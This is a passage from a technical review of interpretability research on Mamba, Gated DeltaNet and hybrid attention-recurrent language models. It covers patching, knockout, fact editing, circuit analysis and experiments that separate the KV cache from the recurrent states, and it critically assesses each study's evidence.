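Most of this work on recurrent models uses the residual stream. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared features from Mamba and a transformer by how strongly their activity correlated, and found most of them quite similar. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues paired each of 12,288 features from a 130-million-parameter Mamba with its best match in Pythia, a 70-million-parameter transformer, and classed 99.98% of them as aligned.

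That figure depends on a lenient threshold. Nagaraj and colleagues scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens that activated both features by the number that activated at least one. They counted a score above 0.35 as aligned, and chose this threshold after seeing that all scores lay between 0.23 and 0.41. Even the best pair disagreed on more than half of the tokens that activated either feature. Two unrelated features that were each active on 55% of tokens would score 0.38 by chance. The researchers acknowledge that they had no chance baseline, so the result is little evidence that the two models share features.

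In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the recurrent state itself, mainly in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers. Each feature is the product of two vectors, like the matrix kvᵀ that the layer adds for a token. In one head, 316 of 2,048 features were active on test texts. One responded to punctuation next to list numbers, and another to fragments of newly introduced names.

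Because a feature has the same form as a write, Young could remove the model's own write at one token, insert the feature in its place, and compare the final predictions with the originals. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, inserting the feature changed the predictions less than deleting the write did. At layer 9, the median KL divergence was 0.40 with the feature, 1.09 with the write deleted and 2.02 with a random replacement. The ranking of these three conditions is more reliable than the sizes of the effects. Deleting all the writes associated with the main group of features, over 20 whole passages, raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token, which is hard to reconcile with such large effects from single writes.

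Young also derived a formula for how adding a feature to the state changes a later token's score. The change is roughly the product of three numbers: the decay since the feature entered the state, the match between the feature and the later query, and the match between the feature and that token's output vector. For eight features in the small Qwen model, the formula accounted for a median of 98% of the variation in measured effects.

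The method has not carried over reliably to other models. Features beat deletion at 88.1% of positions in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, but at only about 45% in a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 and 48%, no better than chance, in Qwen3.5-4B. The formula also failed on the larger Qwen and on Mamba-2. The dictionary for Qwen3.5-4B reconstructed states more accurately than the one for the smaller model, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features can replace the model's writes. Even in the small Qwen model, fewer than 1% of features reappeared when Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, so a single feature is weak evidence of a unit that the model uses.

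## Interventions in purely recurrent models

Probes and feature dictionaries can show what a recurrent state contains, but not how the model uses it. Recurrent models have no cache entries to delete or swap, so a researcher can test this by changing the gates, the whole state, the layer's output, or what a token writes to the state. Changing the output at one position affects only what that token retrieved, while changing the state affects everything stored in it.

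In the earlier three-key example, the delta rule ended with the state (5.84, 8.12), and the third key returned 10. Suppose a researcher wants it to return 20. The smallest edit that does this adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) to the state. The first key then returns 11.84 instead of 5.84, and the second returns 16.12 instead of 8.12. No edit to the state could change only the third answer, because the first two answers determine both of its components. With the softmax cache, the researcher would replace the third stored value, which would change the first answer by less than 0.01 and the second by about 0.18.

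Removing a token can also mean two things. If the researcher sets the third token's write strength to 0, the layer skips the update and the state stays at (5, 7). If they set only its value to 0, the layer still erases what the third key retrieves, so the state becomes (−0.16, 0.12) and the first two associations are almost gone. Mamba has no erasing step, but zeroing a token's value still leaves the fading that the token caused.

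Nearly all published experiments on purely recurrent models use Mamba (2023) or its successors, with sizes between 130 million and 7 billion parameters. None of the models below uses the delta rule, so the results may not carry over to layers that do, like those in Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3.

### Locating and editing facts

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared a Mamba model with Pythia, a transformer, both with 2.8 billion parameters. They applied activation patching to 400 facts. For example, they copied one internal vector at a time from a run on "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model completes with "basketball", into a run with Pelé as the subject, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

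effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

Each p is the probability of "basketball". The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the answer.

In Mamba, patching restored the answer at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. Patching the end of the prompt did almost nothing up to layer 46 of 64, but restored the answer almost completely after that. Patching works in the same two places in transformers, where the layers that process each token separately matter mainly at the subject and attention matters mainly at the end of the prompt. Mamba's recurrence also mattered mainly at the end, but none of its components mattered mainly at the subject.

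Sharma and colleagues then edited facts with ROME, a method developed for transformers. ROME treats a weight matrix W as an associative memory. It takes the vector k that enters the matrix at the last subject token, finds an output v that would make the model give a new answer, and adds a matrix Δ so that

(W + Δ)k ≈ v

Δ is the product of a column and a row, the same form as a write to a recurrent state. But the edit changes the model's permanent weights, so it applies to every later text. A test on 2,000 invented facts measured whether each edit worked, still worked when the prompt was rephrased, and left related facts unchanged. Edits to any of three matrices in a Mamba layer scored well over a range of early and middle layers. Editing the matrix that produces the layer's output gave the best results, although scores for that matrix fell after about layer 43. Pythia could also be edited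 at a range of layers.

The two models also performed similarly on a third test, which replaced the computation from subject to answer with a linear function. The function gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of the 26 relations for Mamba and in 11 for Pythia.

The comparisons are good because both models went through the same tests. But patching changed one token's vector and ROME changed the weights, and neither edited the recurrent state. The results concern facts learned in training and provide little evidence about facts that a model picks up from its prompt.

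### Blocking information between tokens

Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues used to trace facts in GPT models, is harder to transfer to recurrent models. Sharma and colleagues tried subtracting one token's contribution to another, using the implicit attention map. The model could often still use information from the blocked token, because the short filter before the recurrence had already mixed it into the next three positions. This mixing is hard to remove.

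They therefore used a less precise method. They replaced a token's input to the filter and recurrence with an average over 10,000 tokens, which cut the token off from all later positions across ten layers. Across 700 facts, cutting off the words outside the subject, which mostly express the relation, lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50% in the early-middle layers. Cutting off the subject had the largest effect in the first layers and again around layers 43 to 48. In GPT models, too, the relation mattered in earlier layers and the subject in later ones. But this method can't isolate what reaches the last token, because it also changes every token in between.

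In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) returned to single connections, setting entries of the implicit map to zero across nine neighbouring layers. They used 672 facts that all the main models answered correctly. They tested Mamba and Mamba-2 at several sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba and, for comparison, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The table shows how the probability of the right answer changed.

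| Blocked source | Transformers | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | clear drop in upper-middle layers | clear drop in upper-middle layers |
| Relation | GPT-2: large drop in early layers | strong effect only in later layers |
| First token | large drop in nearly all models | little effect |
| Last token itself | little effect | Mamba and Falcon-Mamba: a drop, then a sharp rise, in late layers |

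The difference at the first token probably arises because softmax weights must add up to one, while a recurrent layer has no such constraint. An attention head with nothing to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token.

The relation results seem to conflict with those of Sharma and colleagues, who found an effect in earlier layers. But Sharma and colleagues blocked relation words from every later token, while Endy and colleagues blocked them only from the last one. Information about the relation may pass between earlier tokens first and reach the last token late, which would explain both results, but neither experiment tests this.

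When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's connection to itself in Mamba's final nine layers (last row), the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. Removing information shouldn't by itself make a model almost certain of the right answer, so the intervention probably has some other effect as well. They don't explain the result, but they acknowledge that the artificial intervention itself could change the probabilities. The subject result is more credible, because the drop is confined to certain layers and recurs across sizes and designs. A small drop is harder to interpret, because information may still leak through the filter.

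Recurrent models also allow a knockout with no direct counterpart in attention. Each channel in Mamba has its own learned decay rate, so Endy and colleagues could block only the slowest-fading third of channels. This had nearly the same effect as blocking every channel, while blocking the fastest-fading third had almost none. The subject's influence on the last token therefore seems to travel mainly through slowly fading parts of the state.

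### A partial circuit for names

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for its behaviour on one task. One of the best-known examples, in GPT-2 small, is for indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) explains that "name mover" heads attend from the last word to the earlier names and copy the one that isn't repeated. Other heads suppress the repeated name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at about 80%.

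Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for a similar circuit in a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. They used prompts with three names. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the prompt ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The model answered correctly (here, "Lucas") about 96% of the time.

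To find where information moves between tokens, researchers replaced the inputs to each layer's filter and recurrence with vectors from a different prompt, so that no layer could pass on the right names. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that raised accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always the first to be restored. Layer 15 was also in every final set of restored layers, while layer 0 was in only 18% of them.

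Patching parts of layer 39's filter showed that it moves each name one position forward before the recurrence stores it. When a comma follows "Isaac", for example, the recurrence takes the name from the comma's position. A researcher who edited only the input at the name's own position would miss it.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso changed the model's answer by editing the vectors that enter the recurrence just after a name. They computed an average vector for each name, then subtracted the original name's average and added another's. The model then preferred the new name in more than 95% of cases. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they were much less compatible with those from the two name positions in the second sentence. The edit can be this precise because it changes the vector before the layer merges it into the state.

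An automated search also found a sparse network that reached 88% accuracy on held-out examples. This explanation is less complete than the one for GPT-2, where researchers have assigned roles to groups of attention heads. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know what information passes between tokens before layer 39 or how later layers turn that layer's output into a name. They also studied only one task in one small model.

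### Editing the state itself

The interventions so far mostly change vectors or connections that belong to particular tokens. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, edited the state directly in Mamba, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. They calculated how a small change to each layer's state would alter the network's final vectors, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gave them a direction in the state for each word in the vocabulary, which they could use to read or edit the state.

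Reading words from the recurrent state worked well. In one prompt, Mamba-2 had to name the country north of the U.S. state that contains the Space Needle. In one layer's recurrent state, "Seattle" ranked first from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt, although the prompt never mentions the city. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 words partway through and returned at the end.

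Editing was less reliable. Wang and Reid added a word's direction to the state and asked the model to name the inserted word. Mamba-3 ranked it first in 49 of 101 trials, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99 and Mamba in none of 99. They also tested whether a model could reason from an edited concept. For example, replacing Brazil with Mexico as an unstated step in a question about language should change the answer to "Spanish". Editing Mamba-3's state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, but editing the state and the residual stream together produced it in none. The models often answered with the inserted concept itself, such as "Mexico".

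This difficulty isn't specific to recurrent states. With a different kind of edit, the three Mamba models each gave the requested answer in 6 or 7 of 90 trials, and Pythia did so in 5. Without any edit, each of the four models answered only 19 to 27 of the 90 questions correctly, so their weak reasoning also limits what we can conclude from the test.

Transformer methods therefore carry over best where a recurrent model still has one vector per token. These methods include patching, weight editing and the steering vectors that Paulo and colleagues added to the residual stream. Knockout carries over approximately, because the filter leaks information. Editing the state can redirect a model, but so far much less reliably than changing a name before the layer stores it.

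### Steering through bottlenecks

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, report a much simpler intervention that improves performance. They identified layer 20 of a 130-million-parameter Mamba as a layer that forces information through too few channels. They divided its activations into 768 subspaces and judged 668 of them sensitive to the gate that controls how strongly each token updates the state. They multiplied 435 of these by 5, because removing any one of them lowered next-word accuracy by at least 2%. They multiplied another 155 by 2.

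Mohan and colleagues chose these settings using general text and did not adjust them for each task. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The small Mamba's score rose from 84% to 92% for finding a planted sentence and from 66.7% to 76% for answering questions.

The evidence for a bottleneck is weaker than these gains suggest. The method amplifies 590 of 768 subspaces, or 77%, which is too many to call a narrow channel. Mohan and colleagues also report a gain of 17.5% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But in their comparison of steering targets on the same benchmark, the model scored 72.5% with steering at layer 20, the same as without steering. It scored 67.0% when they steered random subspaces, so the choice of target matters, but this comparison shows only that the chosen target does no harm. LongBench v2 normally tests understanding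 of long documents, but they cut the inputs to 256 tokens and even the unsteered model scored 100%, so that result can't measure long-context ability.

Mohan and colleagues also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. At 130 million parameters, it averaged 81.7% on their version of the RULER recall tests, compared with 72.6% for the original. But Stable-Mamba combines seven changes, and they acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to test each one separately. One change adds sparse attention, which could improve recall whether or not layer 20 was a bottleneck.

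### Two sets of heads that pass the same test

Even when an intervention succeeds, other components may also be responsible for the behaviour. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested this on the state sink, their term for the update gate opening unusually wide at boundary tokens, such as a newline or the marker that begins a text, in many Mamba heads or channels. The name comes from the attention sink, the heavy weight that transformers put on the first token.

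Jiang and Zhang selected two sets of 254 heads from the 5,120 in a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters. The first set contained heads whose gates respond to the start marker but not to other boundary tokens, and the second contained the heads with the highest activation. The two sets had only 13 heads in common. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each set had 251 heads, with 11 in common.

They silenced the output of each set of heads and measured how much worse the model predicted the first eight tokens of a text and the newlines in it. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats, minus the increase from silencing the same number of random heads.

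| Silenced heads | 1.3B, start of text | 1.3B, newlines | 2.7B, start of text | 2.7B, newlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Set B | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Shared heads only | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| A without shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| B without shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Both sets pass the test in every column. A researcher who found only set A would have causal evidence for it and might call it the circuit, although set B has a larger effect.

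The lower rows, which leave out the shared heads, narrow this conclusion. In three of the four columns, one of the remaining groups does no more damage than random heads. Two completely separate groups both matter only for newlines in the larger model. Still, the shared heads don't account for the whole result, because at least one remaining group in every column has a clear effect of its own.

The gates that identified set A also don't seem to explain why its heads matter. Resetting those gates changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In Mamba-2, the reset left a learned default in place, so it was milder than closing the gates completely.

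Set A matters for recall. Silencing it in the larger model reduced success at finding a planted item in 1,024 tokens from 30 of 30 trials to none, while silencing an equal number of random heads had no effect. Silencing heads outside the set with similarly strong gates also did no harm. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, however, silencing the comparable channels outside the selected set also reduced success to zero.

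As a simple check, Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting a second set by a different rule, then silencing the parts that the two sets don't share. They also call for re-examining earlier claims, including those of Sharma and colleagues. Re-examining those claims is less pressing, because Sharma and colleagues relied on interventions rather than gate readings and used the first Mamba, in which channels don't share a gate. For the name circuit, removing layer 39 damages the answer, so the layer is needed. But the search always restored the most helpful layer first, so it could have missed other combinations that also work.

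### Whether transformers have unique circuits

Jiang and Zhang suspect that the problem arises because all channels in a Mamba-2 head share one gate. They report no such failure in four Pythia transformers. In Pythia, silencing the heads that attend strongly to the first token did more damage than silencing random heads, while silencing the few heads that responded to two kinds of boundary token made almost no difference. But they don't report comparing two rival sets in Pythia, as they did in Mamba-2, so these results can't show that transformer circuits are unique.

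Other work suggests that circuits often aren't unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed, and found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of pre-trained models. It found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

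Different circuits for one task aren't always equally good explanations, however. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable analysis choices and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) had found that small changes in method can greatly alter how well a circuit seems to account for a model's behaviour. Non-unique circuits are therefore not limited to recurrent models. They may be more common there, but testing that would require running the two-set check on recurrent models and transformers trained on the same data.

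## Interventions in hybrid models

A hybrid model stores earlier text in both a KV cache and recurrent states, so an experimenter can delete or swap one and leave the other intact, which is impossible in a purely recurrent model. Most such experiments are designed to test how attention and recurrent layers each contribute to retrieval, meaning exact recall of something in the prompt.

### Gather heads and aggregate heads

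In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) first traced retrieval to a few heads in a transformer, Llama-3.1-8B. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark where the model answers with a letter, so a correct response requires both knowledge of the right answer and retrieval of its letter from the prompt.

Removing layers from the end of the network one at a time steadily lowered scores on six tests of knowledge and common sense, while the MMLU score barely moved until one particular layer was removed, when it collapsed. The shortest network that still did well needed both of its last two layers (16 and 17), but only one head in each. With only those two heads left in the last two layers, the model scored 66.3% on MMLU. Without either one, it scored 24% to 26%, which is what guessing among four letters gives. The knowledge scores stayed at 39%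 throughout these head removals.

The gather head, in layer 16, collects the content of each answer option at the option's last token, a line break. The aggregate head, in layer 17, then attends from the end of the prompt to those line breaks and gives most weight to the one that holds the right option.

The complete model does not depend entirely on either head. When the full Llama looked up values in a dictionary of 20 entries, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. Other heads can evidently do some of the same work, and accuracy on MMLU fell to chance only after Bick and colleagues had removed those other heads.

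Purely recurrent models had similar heads, but their implicit attention maps were smoother, with some weight spread to neighbouring tokens. Falcon-Mamba needed four aggregating channels to reach 86% of its full MMLU score.

In hybrid models, attention performs the aggregation step. In Zamba2-7B, which has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads at the final position only, so the heads could still gather information earlier in the text. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge scores stayed at about 70%. The intact recurrent layers did not make up for the loss.

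They also replaced each layer of Llama with a Mamba-2 layer trained separately to imitate it. The assembled model scored 33% on MMLU, against 67% for the original. Restoring one original layer usually left the score unchanged or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%, and restoring only that layer's aggregate head raised it to 44%. A version whose layers had also been trained together scored 60.7%, so the 33% score overstates the weakness of recurrent layers.

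### How few attention heads are enough

If retrieval depends on a few heads, a hybrid should need attention only in those heads. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, ranked the 512 heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much worse the model did at dictionary lookup without each one. They kept the top few, replaced the rest with recurrent heads and retrained the model. The last two columns give the hybrid's average score as a percentage of the original model's.

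| Attention heads kept | Dictionary lookup (%) | Retrieval-heavy tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 49.2 | 101.4 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 101.3 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 101.9 |

The recurrent heads still took some part in retrieval. In the hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads, removing any one of 11 attention heads or 5 recurrent heads pushed lookup accuracy below 70%. Shrinking the recurrent state to an eighth of its size lowered the retrieval-heavy score from 95.8 to 90.0, and shrinking it to a sixteenth lowered the score to 81.0.

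Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, found a similarly sparse set of heads in another transformer, Qwen3-1.7B. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a prompt that contained a different answer, and held later attention outputs fixed so that other heads couldn't compensate. A head counted as critical for retrieval if the swap removed at least 1% of the model's preference for the right answer, and only 29 of the 448 heads met this low threshold. The critical heads were scattered, and ten layers contained both critical and replaceable heads.

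They then converted three quarters of the heads to Gated DeltaNet. When they kept attention in the heads with the highest scores, the hybrid found a single planted item 98.7% of the time in texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The rate was 85.6% when they kept the same number of attention heads in every layer, and 59.4% when they chose the heads at random across the network. Switching off whole layers can therefore hide how few heads retrieval depends on.

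Both projects converted a trained transformer whose heads had already specialized. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, studied three models that were hybrids from the start: Jamba-Mini and two sizes of Google's RecurrentGemma. None of them could find a sentence planted in a long text when all attention heads were switched off during generation, even if the prompt repeated the text and the question. Keeping about 15% of the heads in Jamba was enough for nearly perfect retrieval and left its MMLU score about 6 points below normal, compared with 42 points below with no attention heads.

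Michalak and Abreu removed attention and showed that it is necessary for retrieval. They also concluded that the recurrent layers contribute nothing, but they never removed those layers, so they did not test whether attention is sufficient. All 100 of their prompts also contained the same planted sentence.

### Removing each kind of layer in turn

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed each kind of layer from two small hybrid models. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers, and Falcon-H1-0.5B runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side in all 36 layers.

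| Removed | Qwen, MMLU (%) | Qwen, perplexity | Falcon, MMLU (%) | Falcon, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.9 | 7.6 | 56.8 | 5.6 |
| Recurrent part | 25.0 | 268,337 | 22.4 | 295 |
| Attention part | 21.4 | 625 | 22.8 | 17.7 |

Removing either kind of layer lowers MMLU scores to chance, so both kinds matter. Perplexity rises far more when the recurrent layers are removed, which Borobia and colleagues take as a sign that these layers contribute most to ordinary next-word prediction.

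The Qwen figures exaggerate this difference. They compare removing 18 layers with removing 6, and skipping a layer in Qwen also removes the part that processes each token separately. The first layer, which is recurrent, also has a large effect. When Borobia and colleagues removed six layers at random, perplexity rose to 204,370 in the one trial that removed the first layer and averaged 350 in the other four. Falcon allows a fairer comparison because each removal takes one component out of every layer and leaves the rest of the layer in place. Perplexity still rose 53-fold without the recurrent part and 3.2-fold without attention.

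If removing either part of a hybrid model drops its score to chance, the score can't show what each part does. These models also had to work without the removed part at every step. A more selective experiment keeps all the layers running and removes only what one layer has stored.

### Keeping one memory and dropping the other

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, call their version of this split-prefill. It divides a prompt into a context, such as a dictionary or an instruction, and a question about it:

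1. The model processes the context, and the researchers save its KV cache and its recurrent states.
2. They start from an empty memory and restore both records, only the cache, or only the states.
3. The model processes the question with all its layers working normally, and then answers.

The experiments used four tasks. In one, the model looked up a value in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, and in another it gave the item at a specified position in a short list. In the language task, the model received an instruction to answer only in a particular language, one of 18, and then a question in English. In the persona task, it received a description of a character, such as a pirate, and a neutral question, and a separate language model judged whether the answer was in character. The table gives the success rates in percent.

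| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | Cache only | States only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | Cache only | States only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| List position | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

Neither model answered any of 600 dictionary questions correctly with only the states. With only the cache, both almost always failed to follow the language instruction, although its words were still available to attention.

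A result of zero in such an experiment can come from a software fault. Much of the public code for hybrids uses a restored state only when it processes one token at a time. If it receives the question as a block, it starts from an empty state without warning, so the restored states seem to contain nothing. Afendulev and colleagues therefore checked for each model that restoring the state changed its output. One model failed the check until they fed it the question token by token.

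The same pattern appeared in Kimi Linear, the forerunner of Kimi K3. With only its cache, it answered 94% of dictionary questions and followed no language instructions; with only its states, it followed 77% of the instructions and answered none of the questions. The division was less clear in the larger Falcon models. Falcon-H1-34B followed the language instruction in 41% of cases with only its states and 25% with only its cache, and it stayed in character more often with only its cache (33% against 18%). Falcon-H1-7B also stayed in character slightly more often with only its cache. In models that run attention and recurrence side by side, the cache may take over some control of style as the models get larger, though Falcon-H1-34B had only one run.

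### Swapping the states

Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that resetting one record is unnatural. The cache and states normally develop together, token by token, so a model has never had to work with a full cache and empty states. Some of the failures could come from this mismatch and be weak evidence of what the missing record contained.

Their second intervention, state-swap, avoids empty records. They wrote contexts in pairs, giving each context its own dictionary and language instruction. For example, a key might have different values in the two contexts, and the instruction might be to use French in one and German in the other. After the model processed each context separately, the researchers combined the cache from the French context with the states from the German one and asked a single question.

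Qwen3.5-4B answered in German with the value from the French context in all 300 trials, and did the equivalent in all 300 trials with the roles reversed. Falcon-H1-3B got both the value and the language right in 99% of trials. The success rate was 98% to 100% in Kimi Linear, 87% to 89% in Falcon-H1-7B and about 72% in Falcon-H1-34B, where the value always followed the cache but the language followed the states less reliably.

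The swap answers part of the objection, because both records came from ordinary text and the model still took the fact from one and the language from the other. But it shows only which record determines the output when the two disagree, not whether the other record could have done so alone. To test that, an experimenter could combine a cache that contains a language instruction with states from a text that has none. Afendulev and colleagues report no such combination, so the claim that the cache can't control the language by itself still rests on the unnatural reset.

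Another test separated stating an instruction from following it. The model was told to answer only in a certain language, then asked which language it had to use. With only its cache, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name ("French") in 90% of answers and the language's own name for itself ("Français") in 5%. With only its states, the figures were 10% and 95%. The cache was enough for the model to report the instruction in English but not to follow it. The test covered only 20 languages, and Falcon-H1-3B did not show the same reversal. With only its states, it gave the language's own name in just 10% of answers.

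### Words that were never in the list

The states hold some information about the context's content. Afendulev and colleagues used two tests from research on human memory. In one, the model processes a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and must answer whether the word "sleep" was in it. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

| Model and memory | Related word, absent | Unrelated word, absent | Word present |
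|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, cache only | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, states only | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, cache only | 5% | 1% | 71% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, states only | 45% | 0% | 72% |

With both records, neither model accepted any absent word. With only its states, Qwen could identify the list's topic but could hardly distinguish a listed word from a related one. An overlapping store would produce this kind of error, because a query for "sleep" partly matches what the layer wrote for "bed" and "dream".

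The other test used compounds that shared parts with words in a list, such as "sunlight" after "sunflower" and "moonlight". With only its states, Qwen3.5-4B accepted such compounds in 32% of cases when both parts had appeared, 18% when only the first had, and 5% when only the second had.

Neither effect is consistent across model sizes. In Qwen3.5-27B, the related word misled the model in 29% of cases with either record alone, and a compound with one familiar part was about as likely to mislead it as a compound with two. The results therefore support the claim that a state can hold the gist of a list without its exact items, but they don't establish a general rule about how hybrids store words.

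### How recurrent layers direct the lookup

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that the recurrent layers determine which entry attention looks up, although the evidence so far suggests that these layers have little to do with retrieval. They used prompts that listed eight key-value pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and then asked for the value of one key. They worked mainly with Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers, and treated each run of three consecutive recurrent layers as a block.

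To find where the lookup happens, researchers cut the network off after each layer in turn. The shortened model did no better than guessing until it included the attention layer at position 19 (counting from 0), which they call the reader. With that layer, it recovered 67% of the full model's advantage over guessing.

They then removed blocks by setting the recurrence's output to zero and keeping everything else. They measured accuracy, the reader's attention to the right entry, and the gap between the model's scores for the right value and a wrong one.

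| Removed block | Accuracy | Score gap | Reader's attention to the right entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.8 | 83% |
| Layers 0–2 | 1% | close to 0 | 6% |
| Layers 16–18 | 100% | 11.6 | 6% |

Zeng and colleagues call layers 0–2 the Encode block. Retrieval fails without it, but accuracy returned to 100% when they replaced it with a fixed linear function that treats each token separately. The block does more for ordinary text, since the replacement raised perplexity from 10.6 to 44.7. The retrieval result shows that a recurrent layer can be indispensable without being needed as a memory. This fits the random removals by Borobia and colleagues, in which losing the first layer did most of the damage.

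Layers 16–18, just before the reader, form the Address block. Removing this block stops the reader from finding the entry, but attention layers 23 and 27 still recover the right answer, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the block's effect.

Transplanting the Address block's output between prompts shows the block's role. The researchers used pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different queries, such as "banana" and "ginger". At the last position of the ginger prompt, they replaced the Address block's output with its output from the banana prompt. The model then gave the value for banana in 99% of 100 pairs, and the reader's attention moved to the banana entry. The rates for two other prompt layouts were 97% and 98%. Transplanting any other block's output had no effect. Transplanting a single layer of the Address block also had no effect, so a search through one layer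 at a time would have missed the mechanism.

The Address block mainly affects the reader's query rather than the stored keys. Zeng and colleagues tested this by computing the reader's weights with a query from a run without the block and keys from a normal run, then with a normal query and keys from the run without the block. The reader picked the right entry in only about half the prompts when the query was altered, but in all of them when the keys were.

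The information comes from the block's recurrent states. The researchers ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the states of layers 16–18 from the banana prompt into the ginger prompt, and let the model process the final token. The model answered for banana in 99% of cases. Replacing only the block's input at the final token, without changing the states, had no effect.

Zeng and colleagues compare their reader to an aggregate head and the Encode block to a gathering step. The Address block adds a step to the earlier gather-and-aggregate account, which described how heads find an entry but not how the model determines which entry to look for.

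### Before and after the question

Afendulev and colleagues found that the states alone can't retrieve a value, while Zeng and colleagues found that the states carry information about what to retrieve. These findings are consistent because the two groups intervened at different points in the prompt.

Split-prefill divides the prompt between the dictionary and the question, before the model has processed the key it will need. If the recurrent states are emptied at that point, the recurrent layers still process the question, which refills the states, and they build the right query. Attention then finds the value in the cache. If the cache is emptied instead, the recurrent layers can build the same query, but attention has no dictionary entries to read. The state-swap works the same way because the shared question comes after the exchange.

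Zeng and colleagues copied the states after the model had processed the question. By then the states held the name of the requested key, which attention could use to search an intact cache, so the experiment doesn't show that a state could supply the value itself.

Another result from Afendulev and colleagues fits this account. When they kept all the states of Qwen3.5-4B but only the caches from the lower half of its attention layers, retrieval failed. According to Zeng and colleagues, the readers in that model are layers 19, 23 and 27, which are all in the upper half.

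The timing may also explain an apparent conflict with the translation experiments of Kvedaras and Rasymas. In those experiments, Kimi Linear recalled no access codes when its states were empty, whereas Afendulev and colleagues found that it answered 94% of dictionary questions with empty states. If the translated prompt already included the question, emptying the states would have erased the question as well as the document. The translated cache was also less accurate than the model's own, which could have contributed.

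A direct test, which neither group reports, would put the question before the dictionary. The states at the cut would then contain the question, so emptying them should do more harm, unless attention could recover the question from the cache.

### From Qwen to Granite, and to larger models

The Address block appears to have a similar function in models from different companies. Zeng and colleagues moved blocks between Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, two models whose recurrent layers use different update rules. They fitted linear maps to translate between the models' internal vectors and changed no weights. The table shows the receiving model's accuracy after each replacement.

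| Donor and receiver | Block removed | Linear function instead | Donor's block, recurrence off | Donor's block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
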